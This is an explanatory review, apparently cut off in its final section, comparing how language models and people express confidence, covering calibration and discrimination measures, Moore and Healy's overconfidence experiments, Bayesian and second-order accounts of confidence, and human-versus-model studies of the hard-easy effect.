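# Whether language models' confidence resembles human confidence, and whether it should be computed separately from the answer

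## What a confidence score is, and how human confidence goes wrong

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. It usually answers factual questions, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. A confidence score is a number meant to express how likely an answer, or a set of answers, is to be correct. People who take advice from these systems need this score to decide what to check, and engineers need it to decide when a system should hand a question to a person.

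When asked for a confidence score, language models often give one that is too high. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, cite earlier studies in which the scores usually fell between 80% and 100%. Psychologists have documented overconfidence in people since the 1970s. It is greatest on hard questions and shrinks, or turns into underconfidence, on easy ones. Xu and colleagues asked whether language models err in the same way. They also proposed Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE), which asks a model how many of a set of questions it can answer correctly and collects the answers in a separate prompt. Their work addresses both whether a model's confidence resembles a person's and whether confidence becomes more accurate and harder to manipulate when it is produced separately from the answer.

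### Three ways to obtain a score

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how sure they were. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) uses this question as an example of a standard method, which works equally well on a language model. The figures below are invented for illustration.

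Verbal confidence is a score that the model writes as text. When prompted for an answer and a percentage, the model might write "(a), 95%". It produces the "95" the same way as any other text, and nothing in the procedure ties that number to the probabilities the model computed for its answer.

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. If the model gives "a" a probability of 0.88 and "b" 0.12 when it writes the letter of its choice, and it chooses "a", the score is 0.88. Xu and colleagues used the probability of the first token this way. The method requires access to these probabilities, which companies that sell a model as an online service do not always provide.

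Sampling-based confidence needs no such access. The experimenter asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers agree. If eight of ten replies choose "a", the score is 0.8. Xu and colleagues drew three replies per question and combined them with the confidence stated in each. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) note that this resembles a theory of human confidence that Asher Koriat published in 2012. In that theory, a person feels certain to the extent that the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another.

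So one model can have confidence scores of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.80 on the same question. We can't tell from a single answer which score is best, because the answer is either right or wrong. We need many answers to judge a score, and there are two different things to judge.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model attaches 75%, three quarters are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The experimenter sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence (Xu and colleagues use ten groups) and computes

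ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m, accuracyₘ is the share of them that are correct, and confidenceₘ is their average score. The vertical bars discard the sign of each gap, so overconfidence in one group cannot cancel underconfidence in another. A low ECE is good.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance level is 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

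Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right, and gives each answer a confidence of 70%. All ten answers fall into one group, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero and the calibration is perfect. But the scores don't help a user decide which answers to check, because the three wrong answers have the same score as the right ones. All 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so AUROC is 0.5.

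If the same model instead gives 95% to each of its seven right answers and 85% to each of its three wrong ones, every right answer outranks every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. But its ECE is poor, at 0.7 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.29. Someone could correct these scores by testing the model on questions with known answers and learning that its "85%" means "probably wrong". Such relabelling could not separate right answers from wrong ones for the model that says 70% every time.

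The difference matters for any claim that a new method improves confidence. Suppose a model gets four of ten hard questions right and says 90% each time, for an ECE of 0.5. If a change of prompt makes it say 50% each time, the ECE falls to 0.1, but the score is still the same for every answer, so it still can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Real models can also do better on one measure than the other. Steyvers and Peters show results on multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model long since superseded. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.778, but was higher than its accuracy. They also report that, across studies, token-probability confidence consistently discriminates better than verbal confidence.

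A score can also refer to a whole set of questions, as when a student leaves an exam expecting to have got seven out of ten right. An experimenter can check that estimate against the number correct. But the estimate doesn't rank the ten answers, so it cannot show whether the student was more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

### How people misjudge themselves

In the classic experiments, people answered general-knowledge questions and gave a probability that each answer was right. In Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's (1980) summary of the typical result, answers given a probability of 0.7 were right about 60% of the time, and answers given 0.9 were right about 75% of the time. When people said they were absolutely certain, they were still wrong on about one answer in five, and they were willing to bet money on being right.

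Moore and Healy separated three errors that had all been called "overconfidence." Overestimation is believing one's score is higher than it is, as when a student who got three questions right thinks she got five. Overplacement is overrating one's performance relative to others, as when a student thinks hers was the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers typically test for it by asking people for a range that is 90% likely to contain some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, and find that the ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

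Asking for confidence one question at a time mixes overestimation with overprecision. A person who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur is both overestimating her performance and overrating the precision of her knowledge. By Moore and Healy's count, about 74% of studies of overestimation had used this format. Asking people to estimate their score on a whole quiz reduces the overlap.

Overconfidence also depends on difficulty. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of two-choice questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Noise in the ratings may explain part of this hard-easy effect. Overplacement, which means overrating oneself relative to others, follows the opposite pattern. People rate themselves above average at driving and at getting along with others, which most find easy, and below average at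 juggling and riding a unicycle. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, participants gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon.

### Eighteen quizzes

Moore and Healy designed an experiment to observe all these errors at once. They recruited 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University, and each person took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. The quizzes covered six topics, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each. Their order was random, except that every block of three contained one quiz of each difficulty. Participants did not know in advance how hard the next quiz would be.

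Before each quiz, participants divided 100% probability among the eleven possible scores, from 0 to 10, once for themselves and once for a randomly selected earlier participant. They did so again after taking the quiz but before seeing the answers. Then they graded their own work and estimated the other person's score a third time. They earned up to $25 according to their rank on the quiz, and up to $2 for each forecast under a rule that paid the most, on average, for an honest report. A forecast of one score with complete certainty earned $2 if right and nothing if wrong, while an even spread over all eleven scores earned about $1.09 whatever the actual score.

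Moore and Healy, in *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a short conference version of the same study, print the averages for the stage after the quiz and before grading:

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of the other person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 8.26 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 6.15 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.95 |

After easy quizzes, people underestimated their own scores by 0.22 of a point and overplaced themselves by 0.48, once Moore and Healy adjusted for real differences between the two people being compared. After hard quizzes, they overestimated their scores by 0.79 and underplaced themselves by 1.36. Across the 18 quizzes, the more people overestimated, the less they overplaced (a correlation of −0.64). Their estimates of their own scores did not steadily improve over eighteen rounds of full feedback. People were also overprecise at every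 difficulty. Ranges they considered about 90% likely to contain a score contained it 73% of the time.

People underestimated their scores on easy quizzes by only about a fifth of a question. The hard quizzes were also so hard that people had little room to underestimate their scores, since nobody can underestimate a score of zero. In a longer working paper, *Bayesian Overconfidence*, Healy and Moore concede that about half of all the scores were either zero or ten. They reply that the limits on scores explain only part of the result, and that other work found similar patterns when scores had no upper or lower limit.

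Participants made these estimates just after answering the questions. Their earlier forecasts could not reflect difficulty, because they had not yet seen any questions, and averaged between 5.2 and 5.6 at every level of difficulty. The experiment therefore has no human counterpart to a model that reads ten questions and estimates its score without answering them.

### Why the two errors move in opposite directions

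Vanity would be a natural explanation for overestimation, but it fits badly with people who think they are worse than others on the very quizzes where they overestimate most. Moore and Healy's theory does without it. People come to a quiz with a prior expectation of how well they will do. Taking the quiz gives them a gut feeling about their score, and they know that the feeling is imperfect. So they settle on an estimate somewhere between the expectation and the feeling:

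estimate of own score = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × gut feeling

Their only evidence about other people's scores is the same gut feeling. It is weaker evidence about others than about themselves, because a good result may come from their own luck or skill rather than from an easy quiz, which helps everyone. The estimate for others therefore has the same form but gives more weight to the prior expectation.

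Healy and Moore derive both weights from Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, assuming that every quantity follows a bell curve. Let S be the variance (the spread) in how easy quizzes are, L the variance in individual luck and skill, and E the variance of the error in the gut feeling. Then

w for own score = E / (S + L + E)

w for others' scores = (L + E) / (S + L + E)

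The second fraction exceeds the first whenever individuals differ at all. (The 2008 article prints the second fraction in the formula for a person's own score. That must be a slip, since the weight on the prior ought to vanish when a person knows her score exactly.)

Suppose people expect a score of 5 out of 10 before a quiz, and give that expectation a weight of one half when estimating their own score and, correspondingly, three quarters when estimating others' scores. If her gut feeling is accurate, a person who scored 9 estimates ½ × 5 + ½ × 9 = 7 for herself and ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 9 = 6 for others. She underestimates her score by two points and believes she beat the others by one. Under the same assumptions, a person who scored 2 estimates 3.5 for himself and 4.25 for others. He overestimates his score by a point and a half and believes he did worse than the others. If everyone scored the same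 on each quiz, both people are wrong about their rank. The pull towards 5 causes all four errors, and the errors of estimation and placement go in opposite directions because the pull is stronger on the estimate for others.

The weight of one half makes the arithmetic easy but exaggerates the effect. When Moore and Healy fitted participants' estimates statistically, the coefficient on the prior expectation was 0.08 for a person's own score and 0.28 for the other person's. The averages in the table also suggest a smaller effect. Between hard and easy quizzes, actual scores rose by 8.15 points, estimates of own scores by 7.14 and estimates of the other person's by 5.31. The slopes are therefore 0.88 and 0.65, compared with 1 for perfect knowledge. The theory also implies that people should overestimate scores below their prior expectation, which was 5.36, and underestimate scores above it.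 The actual crossover was nearer 7. Moore and Healy suggest this may be because people know more about how they did on easy quizzes than on hard ones.

These errors don't require irrationality. Each estimate is the best that a person with imperfect information can make, and only someone who knows the true score can see the error. Moore and Healy acknowledge that the theory does not explain overprecision or the effects of motivation, and Healy and Moore show that some unusual prior beliefs would remove or reverse the pattern. But anything that combines a fixed expectation with a noisy indication of its own performance will show the hard-easy effect, so finding the effect in a language model would be weak evidence that the model's confidence is formed the way a person's is. The slope is more informative. Confidence that stays near 85% however hard the questions become corresponds to a weight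 close to 1 on a prior expectation of 85%, and the students gave their prior expectations much less weight than that.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Moore and Healy's theory starts from the gut feeling and doesn't explain where it comes from. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares mathematical accounts of how a person arrives at confidence in a simple choice, such as whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right.

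In the first-order account, a single internal signal determines both the answer and the confidence. The person answers "right" if the signal is positive and "left" if it is negative, and is more confident the further the signal is from zero. If rightward motion produces signals around +1 and leftward motion produces signals around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, a signal of +0.5 leads to the answer "right" with 73% confidence. Confidence can never fall below 50%, because the person would have answered "left" if the signal had made "left" more likely.

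People's confidence in their own answers does sometimes fall below 50%, as when they press a key and realise almost at once that it was the wrong one. In the second-order account, confidence depends on which answer the person gave and on a second signal, related to the first but distinct from it. Suppose the first signal was −0.2, so the person answered "left", and the second signal is +1.5. Based on the second signal alone, the chance that "left" is correct would be 5%. But most of this person's answers are right, so having answered "left" is some evidence for "left". Including it raises the chance to 21%, if the noise in the two signals is independent and equally large. That is still well below 50%, so the person has detected an error.

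Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate account, in which the original signal keeps accumulating evidence after the choice. Error detection requires information that did not go into the answer, and this later evidence can provide it, lowering confidence below 50%. Error detection therefore rules out only the simplest first-order account.

Token-probability confidence is first-order. If a model always gives the more probable of two options, the score for its answer cannot be lower than 0.5, as in the dots example. Computing the score separately allows it to fall below 0.5, but Fleming and Daw's simulations show that a separate signal is not enough by itself. When the second signal is very noisy, confidence does a poor job of distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. When it is equally precise and perfectly correlated with the first, the second-order account reduces to the first-order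 one, and error detection disappears. A separate confidence score is therefore useful to the extent that it is informative and its errors differ from the answer's.

The second-order account also predicts that confidence should distinguish correct from incorrect responses better after a response than before it, since the response is part of the evidence. *But I Was So Sure!* (Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń, 2016) tested this. Participants worked on an anagram for 20 seconds, saw a word flash up and said whether it was the solution. Some rated their confidence after responding, some after seeing the word but before responding, and some before seeing the word. Among the 86 people analysed, each step up a four-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of a correct response by about 1.9 when the rating came last, by 1.5 when it came between word and response, and by 1.3 when it came first.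 The middle condition is the closest to a model that has read a question but not yet answered it, and the evidence that it differs from the last is weak, since the difference only just passed a one-sided significance test.

Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, found a sharper contrast between confidence ratings given before and after a task, in which 26 people looked for a faint target among striped patches. Ratings given afterwards rose and fell with each person's performance, more closely for single trials than for sets of five. Ratings given beforehand showed no significant relation to those changes in either case, but people had little to base them on because they had not yet seen the patches. Participants were also underconfident in every condition, so overconfidence is not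 universal in people.

Asking people for their confidence before they answer tends to reduce discrimination, which is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. To improve calibration, AFCE asks a model for its confidence before it answers. The two findings are compatible because they concern different measures, but the human results give no reason to expect that asking early will improve a model's discrimination.

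### Four ways to separate confidence from the answer

Separated confidence is a confidence score produced by a different prompt, readout or model from the one that produced the answer. A percentage written in the same reply as the answer does not qualify. The four main ways to produce a separated score differ in what information can affect the score.

- A prompt before any answer. The model sees the question and estimates its chance of success, or its score on a set, as in AFCE. There is no written answer to evaluate, so the score can reflect the difficulty of the question and the model's general ability, but not a slip in a particular answer. The exception would be a model that works out an answer internally before writing it, much as a person may decide silently before giving a rating.

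- A prompt after the answer. The model receives the question together with a proposed answer and judges whether it is correct. In a version known as P(true), which Steyvers and Peters describe, the score is the probability the model assigns to "true" as against "false". Here second-order confidence is possible, because the answer is available as evidence. Whether a model makes use of it is a separate matter, and Steyvers and Peters suspect that language models may form no such second evaluation unless someone prompts them to.

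- A probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to read likely correctness from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The training requires many questions with known answers and access to the model's internals. Researchers can take the reading before the model answers or afterwards, and the model does not have to put its confidence into words.

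- A second model, which judges the first model's answer. Fleming and Daw introduce their second-order account with exactly this arrangement, one person acting and another rating the action, each with their own view of the evidence. A second model that learned from much the same text as the first may share many of its mistakes, and the correlation between the two then limits how many errors it can catch.

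## Tests that put people and models side by side

Researchers can compare human and machine confidence directly by giving people and models the same questions and rating scale. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, did this in five studies between November 2023 and March 2025. They typed the tasks by hand into the chat windows of ChatGPT, Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) and, in the last two studies, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. They always used the best free version available. The human participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, who earned small bonuses for right answers and for accurate estimates of their own scores.

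### From football to trivia

The first two studies concerned future events. For ten weeks of the 2023–24 American football season, about 50 new people a week (502 in all) predicted the winner of every upcoming game, and ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, and Bard each did so once a week. People got 60.6% right and estimated that they would get 58.7% right. ChatGPT got 66.4% and estimated 67.1%, while Bard got 56.7% and estimated 65.7%. Before the 2024 Academy Awards, 106 people predicted the winners in nine categories, and ChatGPT and Gemini 1.0 Ultra did the same in fifteen runs each. On average, people got 3.65 right and estimated 4.29, ChatGPT got 5.20 and estimated 5.83, and Gemini got 6.13 and estimated 6.13. Overconfidence was modest or absent in both studies, although the chatbots' figures are rough because they come from so few runs.

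The other three tasks had answers that someone already knew. In a drawing game, 164 people had 15 seconds to say what each of 20 amateur sketches showed. In a trivia game, 110 people answered 22 two-choice questions about obscure numbers, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 had). Another 110 people answered 30 two-choice questions about an unnamed American university, based on data that nobody could look up online. Each model played the drawing game 30 times and did each of the other two tasks 100 times. Participants estimated their total score after a short practice round and again after finishing, without seeing the right answers in between.

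| Task | Participant | Score | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings (of 20) | People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 |
| Trivia (of 22) | People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 |
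| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 |
| University (of 30) | People | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 |

### Estimates before and after the task

People lowered their estimates after all three tasks. The models' estimates rose in eight of ten cases, and only Haiku's fell. In the most extreme case, Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in twenty in the drawing game, and its average estimate then rose from 10 to more than 14.

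Cash and colleagues also measured the distance between each participant's estimate and actual score, because a lower estimate is not always more accurate. In the drawing game, people's average error fell by 0.59 sketches, from 2.95 to 2.36. Their average estimate fell by only 0.23, and if everyone had lowered their estimate by that amount, the error could not have fallen by more than 0.23. People must therefore have revised by different amounts, mostly in the right direction. The other two tasks give weaker evidence that people learn from doing badly. On the university questions, the error fell from 4.84 to 4.28, a marginally significant drop. On the trivia questions, people were well calibrated beforehand, but they then lowered their average estimate to 9.69, below the 11 expected from random guessing, and their error did not improve.

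ChatGPT's error in the drawing game grew from 1.47 to 3.67 sketches, and Gemini's error grew in all three tasks. Sonnet's estimate rose in both of its tasks. This reduced its error on the trivia questions, where its first estimate was too low, but increased it on the university questions, where its first estimate was nearly right. The improvement on trivia is therefore poor evidence that the second estimate reflected Sonnet's performance. Haiku is the real exception, since its estimates fell and its errors shrank in both tasks.

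Cash and colleagues attribute the contrast to mnemonic cues, such as the feeling that an answer came easily or not at all. People pick up these cues while working, and the researchers presume that language models have none. The explanation fits the results overall, but it does not fit Haiku well and may not fit later models either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), which had no human participants, reports that several leading models, though not all, learned to reduce their overconfidence, and that none eliminated it.

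In six of the ten cases, the model's confidence estimate was significantly more accurate before it answered than afterwards, while people's estimates tended to be more accurate afterwards. This gives some support to AFCE, although both of the model's estimates came from the same conversation and AFCE uses separate prompts.

### Confidence in single answers

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer as they gave it, so Cash and colleagues could measure discrimination. It was fair in the drawing game, with an AUROC of 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini. On the trivia questions, people's ratings were no better than chance (0.50), and the models ranged from 0.48 for Haiku to 0.65 for Sonnet.

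These figures pool all the answers from each group, which puts people at a disadvantage. If one person says 60% where another would say 90%, the pooled ratings separate right answers from wrong ones less well than either person's own ratings do. Repeated runs of one model use the scale in much the same way, so pooling lowers their scores less. When Cash and colleagues computed AUROC for each participant and then averaged, the human figure for football rose from 0.52 to 0.62. On the university questions, the same change moved people from level with Sonnet and Haiku to slightly ahead of them.

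Steyvers and Peters also object that AUROC depends partly on accuracy, and that the study did not correct for differences in accuracy between people and models. Sonnet had both the best AUROC and the best score on the trivia questions. However, accuracy can't fully explain the AUROC results, because Gemini had the worst score on those questions and an AUROC of 0.62.

People and models were overconfident about the same things in some tasks but not in others. For each question, Cash and colleagues subtracted average accuracy from average confidence, then correlated the differences across participants. In the drawing game, the correlation between people and ChatGPT was 0.91. The correlation between people and each model was between 0.51 and 0.67 on the university questions and close to zero on the trivia questions, where the models mostly agreed with one another.

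### Ten thousand yes-or-no questions

The chatbots in these studies were often about as well calibrated as people, but Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found a much larger gap. To create questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training, they started with facts from Wikidata, a structured database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. A program then derived further facts by logical rules. For instance, if a person is located in Kyoto and Kyoto is located in Japan, then the person is located in Japan. Other rules negated a fact, reversed a relation or chained several steps together. The researchers checked the relations by hand, then had GPT-4o turn the results into 10,000 yes-or-no questions. A wrong answer could come from faulty reasoning or from not knowing the underlying facts.

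Five models answered all the questions. The prompt asked for an answer, the reasoning and the facts used, and then the probability that the answer was correct. The models gave all of this in a single reply, so the test measured ordinary verbal confidence, which is not separated from the answer.

For the human comparison, Sun and colleagues picked 2,000 questions and checked them for ambiguity. They analysed responses from 545 people on Prolific, who each answered ten questions under a payment rule that rewarded honest confidence ratings. People got 66% right and gave an average confidence of 70%. Their most common rating was exactly 50:50, which made up nearly 35% of the total. The models' average confidence was between 85% and 96% and had little relation to how well they performed. GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin toss, but its average confidence was 95%.

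| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Predicted accuracy at 100% confidence | Confidence gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 81% | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 42% | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 84% | 2.65 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 92% | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 84% | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 64% | 0.42 |

The last two columns come from fitting a straight line to each participant group's answers:

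accuracy = a + b × (confidence − 1)

Confidence is written as a fraction, so the term in brackets is zero when confidence is 100%, and a is the predicted accuracy of answers given with complete certainty. The slope b, which Sun and colleagues call the confidence gradient, is the number of percentage points by which accuracy falls when confidence falls by one point. If calibration were perfect, a and b would both equal 1.

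At full confidence, people and GPT-4o are about equally overconfident, by 19 and 16 points. At 90% confidence, the line predicts 76% accuracy for people, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows to 14 points. For GPT-4o it predicts 57.5%, and the gap doubles to more than 32 points. At 50% confidence, people are slightly underconfident, with 54% of those answers correct. For most of the models, then, a small drop in confidence goes with a much larger drop in accuracy.

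### Whether the gradient shows a Dunning-Kruger effect

Sun and colleagues call the steep gradient a "stark manifestation of the Dunning-Kruger effect". That effect, named after a 1999 paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, is the finding that the least skilled people overestimate themselves most. It compares weaker performers with stronger ones, whereas the gradient compares a single model's more confident answers with its less confident ones.

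A steep gradient can also come from a model whose confidence is informative but varies only within a narrow range. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 50% chance on the rest, and gives confidence scores of 98% on the first half and 90% on the second. Accuracy falls by 40 points while confidence falls by 8, so the gradient is 5. Yet the scores perfectly separate the harder questions from the easier ones, and replacing 98% with 90% and 90% with 50% would make the model well calibrated.

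GPT-4o's narrow range of confidence accounts for most of the difference between its slope and people's. In a linear fit of correctness against confidence, the slope equals the correlation between the two, multiplied by the spread of correctness and divided by the spread of confidence. From the published figures, the correlation is about 0.22 for people and 0.30 for GPT-4o, and correctness is about equally spread in both. But the standard deviation of confidence is 20 points for people and under 6 for GPT-4o. This contributes a factor of 3.6 to GPT-4o's roughly fivefold steeper slope, and the rest comes mainly from its higher correlation.

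Llama 3.2's confidence has almost no relation to whether it is right. Yet its gradient of 0.42 is lower than the human one, which on Sun and colleagues' reading would make it less prone to the Dunning-Kruger effect than people are.

The usual comparison, between weaker and stronger models, gives the opposite result from the gradient. GPT-3.5, the least accurate model, overestimates its accuracy by 60 points and o1, the most accurate, by 15, whereas the gradient is steepest for GPT-4o and o1. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) also compares weaker models with stronger ones. When every model's confidence is near 95%, the weakest model must overestimate its accuracy the most, so the pattern needs no special explanation. In the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a podcast interview, Oppenheimer likens Gemini, which performed poorly in the drawing game,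 to unskilled people who are unaware of their lack of skill.

Sun and colleagues defend their label by arguing that a person who sees the name of a Roman emperor may realise that she knows little Roman history, whereas nothing inside a model can indicate what its training text left out. They may be right, but a regression of accuracy on confidence doesn't test this claim. A positive gradient is even weak evidence against it, because it means that confidence is lower where errors are more common.

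### What happens when people see the model's confidence

The claim that models "amplify" human bias comes from a second experiment, with 1,161 people in the analysis. They answered ten of the same questions and could then revise their answers and confidence ratings. Before revising, one group saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, another saw the answer and the model's confidence, and a control group saw neither. Compared with the control group, seeing only the answer raised accuracy by 5.6 points and overconfidence by 4.2. Seeing both raised accuracy by 7.1 points and overconfidence by 7.6. The difference in accuracy between these two groups could be due to chance, but the difference in overconfidence was significant. Showing the model's confidence therefore mainly made people surer of themselves, which is a practical reason to want better confidence scores.

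### Later comparisons

Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, asked 87 Japanese speakers about Japanese geography, culture and history. They put each of 20 questions in open-ended, two-option and four-option forms, and gave GPT-4 the same 60 items 87 times. People's accuracy was 73% in both multiple-choice forms and 52% in the open-ended form, and their average confidence fell from about 71% to 56%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 88% to 78%, but its confidence fell only from about 96% to 93%. Human confidence therefore dropped by about 0.7 percentage points for each point of accuracy lost, compared with about 0.3 for GPT-4.

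Yoshizawa and colleagues ran their queries in December 2025 but used GPT-4, which dates from 2023. The human participants encountered the same facts three times in a fixed order, while each of GPT-4's answers was independent of the others.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested people and three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on whether online comments contained logical fallacies. On a five-point confidence scale, people averaged about 3.9 and the models between roughly 4.0 and 4.7. All three models gave significantly higher ratings than people, but this is overconfidence only if their accuracy was not correspondingly higher. That is hard to judge from a five-point scale, because its points don't correspond to specific levels of accuracy.

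### Why similar scores need not have similar causes

Steyvers and Peters's review lists overconfidence and similar discrimination as traits people and models share, citing Cash and colleagues for both. It adds that recent models translate words such as "likely" into numbers much as people do on average, and that some models predict their own behaviour better than another model's. Among the differences it lists, models are worse than people at separating a speaker's belief from their own when they interpret an uncertain statement. Another difference is that further training can improve both calibration and discrimination in a model, though the gains carry over only partly to new subjects, while feedback improves people's calibration but there is no evidence that it improves their discrimination. An earlier version of the review listed trainability as a similarity.

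Overconfidence may have different origins in people and models. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models acquire some of it in training, because the people who rate their replies tend to prefer ones that sound sure. In people, they note, what looks like overconfidence can be a sensible strategy, depending on the consequences of different mistakes. A side-by-side test measures the same overconfidence whatever its origin. Cash and colleagues accept that similar outcomes do not imply similar processes, and in the Psychonomic Society interview Oppenheimer said he was not sure that the team fully agreed on how similar the processes are.

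A hundred people are a sample of a population, while a hundred runs of Claude Haiku are repeated measurements of one system. In Yoshizawa and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of average confidence was about 15 points between people and about 1 point between runs of GPT-4. Extra runs make the estimate for that model more precise, but they add no information about other models. They also make small differences from people look highly significant. Cash and colleagues also note that they compared average people with some of the best models on the market, since companies don't release the poor ones.

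Testing many models would be closer to testing many people. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested 20 leading models on six benchmarks, without a human group. On factual recall, the models largely agreed on which questions were difficult, and differed mainly in how difficult a question had to be before they reported no confidence. Once Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed. A model can therefore get a respectable AUROC from a general sense of which questions are hard, without information about its own gaps. A person could get the same AUROC by noticing that a name will not come to mind, and the score would not distinguish the two.

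## How stated confidence changes as questions get harder

Models largely agree on which questions are hard, but their confidence may still fall more slowly than their accuracy as questions get harder, which would produce the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in eleven models. The team included Don Moore, whose quizzes with Healy had shown the effect in students. The team calls its finding novel, although Xu and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025.

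### Six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. They classed the other six as chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of these. In five of the six question sets, the model gave some reasoning, an answer and its confidence in a single reply, so the confidence was not separated from the answer.

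The team reported average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%. Weighting their published results by the number of questions in each set gives about 81% and 72%, the same nine-point gap. The averages below, over all eleven models, come from those results.

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 96% | 91% |
| SAT (reading passages) | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% |
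| LSAT (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52% | 69% |

The question sets in the first four rows differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so the apparent hard-easy effect may not be due to difficulty alone. Science questions and reading passages were almost equally easy, yet the models were underconfident by 5 points on one and 12 on the other. The 52% in the HaluEval row is the share of supplied answers that were true, so it doesn't measure difficulty. The researchers supplied these answers, about half of them deliberately false, and told the model that they were its own.

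The logic puzzles allow a cleaner comparison, because the same 86 questions were easy for some models and hard for others. R1, o3 and the two Gemini models got at least 95% right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. Average accuracy was 59 points lower in the weaker group, but average confidence was only 16 points lower.

### Guessing when someone will die

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model is told, for example, that an American man has lived to at least 25. It guesses the age at which he will die and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The guess is more likely to be close enough if the margin is wider or the man is already 80.

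The true probability comes from US Social Security life tables. For a guess of k and a margin of r years, it is

p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance that the person survives to age i, given the age already reached, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Each guess therefore has an exact probability of success, and nobody has to count right and wrong answers. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the probability of success for the best possible guess.

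With a margin of one year, the models' guesses had a 9.6% chance of success on average, and their stated confidence was 34.2%. With a margin of 20 years, the chance of success was 92.0% and the stated confidence was 80.5%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points between the two margins, while the chance of success rose by 82.

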